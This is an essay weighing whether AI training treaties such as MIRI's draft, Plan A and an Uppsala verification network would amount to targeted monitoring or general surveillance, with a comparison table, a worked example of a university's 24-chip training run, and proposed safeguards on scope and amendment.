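Patel accepts that AI companies face a coordination problem, because safety measures slow down any company that adopts them alone. But he thinks regulation to solve it is too dangerous, because a government could interpret terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" however it wants. Officials could call a model deceptive because it criticised their tariffs, or a security threat because it refused to help with surveillance. He would instead ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of AI. He admits he doesn't know how to design a broader system that a government couldn't misuse.

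His objection applies much less to a compute threshold than to rules about a model's behaviour. An official who dislikes a model because it criticises tariffs can't easily claim that its training run of 10²³ FLOP exceeded a limit of 10²⁴. MIRI's draft would be more open to abuse where it lets the agency halt a training run because a model has shown worrying abilities. But Patel's bans on dangerous uses would be harder to enforce than a compute threshold without reading what people ask AI. Prosecuting people after an attack would need less monitoring, but it might come too late if the attack started a pandemic.

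### How much depends on the forecast

Buterin thinks the whole disagreement arises because the two sides expect different futures. Plan A assumes that superintelligence of some kind will arrive by 2040 unless governments make an enormous effort to stop it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. Opponents call the plan naive about cooperation between governments, but Buterin thinks they overlook how naive it is to assume that superintelligence would turn out well by itself, and how much power it could give to whoever controlled it.

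People also disagree about how powerful superintelligence would be, not just when it might arrive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee says an "epistemic chasm" separates him from people who think it would be almost all-powerful. Séb Krier thinks people's reactions depend more on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments. Mowshowitz replies that the answer should depend mainly on whether superintelligence is coming. Krier may be right about what motivates people, but the danger they fear most isn't necessarily the greatest.

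Whether the treaty is worth the risk of misuse depends heavily on how dangerous an AI race would be. Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race, and he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. By these figures, the plan reduces the risk by at least 35 percentage points. If permanent tyranny would be equally bad, the plan is worthwhile unless it adds that much risk of tyranny. Someone who gives his forecast only a 10% chance of being right, and expects little danger otherwise, would see a benefit of about 3.5 points and could much more easily believe that misuse would outweigh it.

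But someone who expects AI to remain ordinary should also expect control over it to give a government less power. It would be more like control over banks or telephone networks, which governments have abused without gaining permanent power over everyone. The third step of the misuse argument is strongest if AI becomes extremely powerful, but a race would then be very dangerous too. To be consistent, a critic has to make the same assumption about how powerful AI will become when judging the treaty and the alternative.

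Buterin suggests that sceptics and people worried about AI agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect such events to happen, and worried people could accept it because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have passed many earlier warning signs almost without noticing. The advantage of waiting is that governments wouldn't have a monitoring system until there was stronger evidence that they needed one. But unless researchers developed secure monitoring equipment in the meantime, governments would have to start with the more intrusive methods.

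Several of the critics' points hold under either forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Governments stretch vague laws, they have little reason to choose the most private equipment, and they could use a selective shutdown switch against companies or people they disliked. A treaty can reduce these risks by forbidding any other use of the data, as the German toll law does, and by leaving out permits for individual chips. A government might ignore those rules under either forecast, but the damage would be much harder to undo if AI had already replaced most of the people who might refuse to carry out the government's orders.

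## Where the line lies between targeted monitoring and general surveillance

A treaty on training could cover only the owners of large numbers of AI chips, or it could also cover people who use AI, study it or own a powerful computer. The table applies the seven tests drawn from Lyon's definition, the European judgments and Bostrom's scenario. Bostrom's panopticon marks the far end of the scale, though nobody proposes it as an AI treaty. "Undecided" means the designers haven't specified the point.

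| Test | Notice of large runs | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Uppsala network | Panopticon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Planned runs | Chips, training, AI researchers | Chips, training, data passing through chips | Power, chip exports, cloud use | People |
| Whom it covers | A few developers | Probably thousands of chip owners, plus researchers | Large chip owners, potentially most AI users | Undecided | Everyone |
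| Whether anyone reads content | No | Inspectors may see training data | Governments might be able to | Undecided | Yes |
| Trigger | Size of run | Size of run or cluster; for researchers, their field | Size of holding; none for users | None for the network | None |
| Storage and use | Undecided | Confidential, no deletion date | Some user data never stored, training methods public | Undecided | Stopping forbidden acts; storage time undecided |
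| Who sees the data | The other government | The agency, and all members after a violation | Two governments, and the public for training | The inspectorate, perhaps members | Monitoring staff and police |
| Recourse for individuals | Undecided | Only for whistleblowers | No clear way to enforce privacy rules | Undecided | Oversight of the officers |

Having developers report their large training runs avoids general surveillance partly because the reports verify so little. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

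Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, extends monitoring to researchers. The treaty's agency could monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted research or now work in a neighbouring field. It could also place auditors permanently inside organisations it considered high-risk.

Under the draft, an inspector may examine all the data for a medium-sized training run, which could include private records. But the developer would supervise the inspector, a log would record the inspector's access, and the rules would protect the data against copying. These limits make the inspection closer to an audit than to bulk interception. MIRI adds in a note that checks on chips should avoid exposing sensitive user data and be narrow where possible.

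Plan A's entries on users depend on its network taps. If governments could read the traffic, the plan would cover most people who use AI, regardless of intent. The records could also be very detailed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps that capture enough evidence to identify each forward pass, a single calculation by a model.

The Uppsala network has so many undecided entries because the same four data sources could yield either monthly site totals or logs of individual customers.

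It is sensible to draw the line between people who take part in the activity a treaty restricts and everyone else. By that test, notices of large training runs and MIRI's chip rules are targeted monitoring. MIRI's research rules are surveillance of people, but only of a selected group. Plan A would cross the line if either government could read users' requests, and the Uppsala network would cross it if it collected customer logs. A treaty that crossed the line would be mass surveillance, but a surveillance state must also use what it learns to control people.

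### Four changes that would cross it

Reading user content would do the most to turn targeted monitoring into general surveillance, because it would extend monitoring from a few thousand organisations to more than a billion people. Enforcing a cap on training probably doesn't require access to that content, but enforcing a list of forbidden uses does.

Registering ordinary computers would have an effect similar to general surveillance, even if nobody read what was on them. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A register limited to those chips would leave out nearly everything people own. If it also covered gaming cards, it would record the households that own them.

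Watching researchers affects far fewer people but intrudes further into their lives. A record of someone's whereabouts can show where she worships or which doctor she sees. MIRI's rule would also apply to people who had stopped doing the restricted work. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement wanted to go further by reserving advanced AI knowledge for researchers with a security clearance. Investigators would check that each one led a stable life, wasn't a political extremist and couldn't easily be blackmailed. Even that would be targeted surveillance, but it would become general if "neighbouring field" came to cover anyone who had taken a machine learning course.

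Information could also pass between inspectors and intelligence services. Under MIRI's draft, members would use their own satellites, signals interception and cyber capabilities to check on each other, within international law, and promise not to interfere when others do the same. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises in their set of arms control agreements, all between two countries. In a treaty among many countries, the promise could give dozens of agencies an excuse to intercept engineers' messages. A police force that obtained a cloud company's customer list from inspectors could also use it in any investigation.

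### A university with 24 chips

Suppose a university owns 24 H100-equivalents and wants to train a model to predict complications after surgery. The model has 3 billion weights and processes 610 billion tokens of medical text and patient records, counting repeats. The run therefore takes

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (6.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 10% above MIRI's reporting threshold and would keep the 24 chips busy for 13 days.

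If governments only notified each other of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the university's run would be about 900 times too small to report, and the monitor would have no information about it to keep or pass on. According to Sastry and colleagues, a 2023 US executive order required reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA. The university's run would have been too small for that rule as well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

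MIRI's draft would put the university's chips on the register and under continuous checks. The university couldn't avoid this by splitting the chips into two groups of 12, since the draft forbids breaking up a cluster for that purpose. The university would also have to keep the chips away from unrelated computers where possible, which would make inspectors less likely to come across other hospital files.

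The run would also need the agency's approval, so the university would have to hand over its training code and let an inspector look at the patient records under supervision. Any copies of the model the agency requested might reveal something about patients too, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The agency would also be allowed to re-run declared work at an agency facility, which could mean moving patient data there.

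The agency could keep the code and the model indefinitely, since the draft sets no deletion date. It couldn't normally share information about the run, but if it found a violation, it would have to give every member enough information to judge the case. Its Director-General could also release details to members or the public if he thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

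The university could remove names from the records before training to limit the intrusion, or shorten the run by a tenth to avoid the report altogether. The agency's council could exempt medical models, though that might not stop inspectors from looking at the data.

Under Plan A, 24 chips are less than 1% of the number a company would have to hold to be included in the first accounting. But Astral Codex Ten's list of duties sets no minimum size for data centres that train models, so the university might later have to put the size of the run in a public database and prove which code it had used. The monitor would then keep and publish facts about the training, but wouldn't need the patient records. The risk would be greater once doctors used the model, because their requests would contain patients' details. If the hospital ran the model on chips with network taps, a government might be able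 to read those requests, store them and pass them to other agencies.

The Uppsala network would probably not notice the run. Twenty-four H100s draw less than 17 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a campus's electricity bill, and a university that owns its chips would not appear in cloud records, though export data might record the purchase. If the university rented chips instead, the network might see its account and when it used them. No one has decided what information the network could keep or pass on.

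The panopticon would film the researchers at their desks and the patients in the clinic, whatever the size of the training run, and could pass anything suspicious to the police.

### Safeguards on scope

Sastry and colleagues published an early list of guardrails. They would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, use methods that preserve privacy, and use controls on computing only for harms serious enough to prevent in advance. They would also review the controls at least once a year and write legal limits into any scheme.

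A high threshold protects privacy most, because people below it don't have to rely on anyone's promises. In early 2024, renting the computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run cost at least $100 million, so a rule at that level would affect only large companies. MIRI's reporting threshold, at about $14,000, protects privacy much less. Using a single threshold for every kind of model also protects privacy, because a special limit for biology models requires finding out what data a developer is using.

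The yearly review is meant to tighten thresholds that have become too loose as algorithms improve, and to relax those that have become too strict because anyone can now buy the controlled product in a shop. Sastry and colleagues accept that consumer hardware may eventually be enough to train dangerous models. They suggest that governments then rely more on other tools and use the large computers they can still control to build defences.

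A ban on other uses of the data has to bind governments as well as inspectors. The confidentiality rules in MIRI's draft apply mainly to the agency, but each government would compile its own chip register and could keep a copy. The draft doesn't forbid police or tax authorities to use that copy. A rule like the one for German lorry tolls would forbid it, and would be more effective if courts also refused to hear evidence obtained in breach of the rule.

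Someone independent also has to check that officials obey. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI can be open to independent audit, but much depends on who controls the auditor. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. The company created the board in 2020 to review its content decisions, and the board's funding eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by having a reviewer it couldn't dismiss, with a guaranteed budget and the power to order deletion. Sastry and colleagues would add court review and a consumer advocate inside the regulator.

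Published inspection records would let outsiders notice if monitoring spread, and they needn't reveal any company's secrets. The agency could report how many sites of each size it had visited, how often an inspector had seen personal data, and how often it had passed information to a government. The United States has recently moved toward secrecy instead. Stanger describes an executive order of June 2026 under which AI companies voluntarily give the government early access to certain models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process, so the public can't tell whether the category has grown.

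If the monitoring system expired unless governments renewed it, they would have to defend it again. Stanger recommends this for small AI systems that serve a local community. In her example, a county historical society's system shuts down after three years unless the board votes to keep it. MIRI's draft has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, and stays in force without being renewed. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that powers will end or shrink. In 2024, the US law that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages was about to lapse, and Congress renewed and widened it. Governments might also fear a sudden race if the whole treaty could lapse. They could give expiry dates only to the most intrusive powers, such as network taps and the monitoring of researchers, and leave the chip register in place.

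### Who could widen the treaty

Under Article III of MIRI's draft, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves keeping it for longer. The Council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes.

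The council has 15 members, and ten must be present. A majority of those present and voting is enough, so six countries could make a lower threshold permanent. No country has a veto, so the change could pass even if the United States and China both voted against it. Amending the treaty's main text requires the agreement of every member, so the draft protects its general purposes much better than the numbers that determine whom it monitors.

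If the Director-General cut the reporting threshold to 10²¹ FLOP, some hobbyists would have to report what they were doing, because a single H100 could reach that threshold in a month and a gaming PC with a fifth of its computing power could reach it in about five. If the council rejected the change after 30 days, the agency could still keep the reports it had received, because the draft doesn't require it to delete them. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again.

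The rules may need to change quickly because a new algorithm might make small training runs dangerous within weeks. As a compromise, emergency orders could tighten the rules only at sites already under inspection, while national legislatures would have to approve any change that brought in new people. MIRI's November 2025 report instead proposes that the United States and China must agree on the council's decisions, but this does little to protect other countries if those two want more monitoring.

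Plan A leaves such decisions to bargaining. Its critic Séb Krier quotes an episode set in 2031 from the AI Futures Project scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents settle the matter. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* emphasises that the deal creates no central planner for the world. That removes one possible source of abuse, but it also means that no fixed procedure would stop two powerful governments from agreeing to monitor more.

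In the Uppsala network, whoever set the automatic triggers would control the scope of monitoring. Making the triggers more sensitive would subject more organisations to inspections without any vote on the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

### Governments that break the rules at home

A treaty can forbid governments to misuse monitoring data against their own citizens, but someone has to be willing to punish those that do. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making a country give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending sabotage and military action. But no article in the draft makes it a violation to spy on citizens with the treaty's equipment.

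The drafters could fairly easily add privacy breaches to the violations that the council can punish, which already include retaliating against whistleblowers and disclosing their identities without authorisation. But most of the existing penalties would suit a privacy breach badly. More monitoring could make the problem worse, and bombing a data centre would be a disproportionate response to a government reading people's chats. Suspending the presumption that members may buy AI chips from each other would be more proportionate.

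The accused government might also have the least monitored computers. MIRI would let inspectors check intelligence and military data centres differently from others. *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the owners of these data centres may not want any monitoring, and concedes that special treatment could make the treaty look unfair. Special treatment would also make it harder to find out whether an intelligence agency was misusing information from the treaty.

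Existing human rights law offers limited protection against surveillance. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, but China has signed it without ratifying it. The United States has ratified it, but neither country lets individuals complain to the UN committee that oversees it.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a technical way to make governments keep their promises. States would deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If the treaty banned searches of private conversations, an agent analysing inspection data would refuse to run one. The proposal still faces technical and legal problems, and a determined government could give the data to a different agent unless the treaty's equipment prevented it.

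Economic pressure has sometimes led governments to limit surveillance. In 2015 and 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic needed those transfers. In 2022 President Biden responded with new limits on intelligence agencies and a review court that could order them to delete data. The court took complaints only from people in approved foreign countries, so Americans at home couldn't use it.
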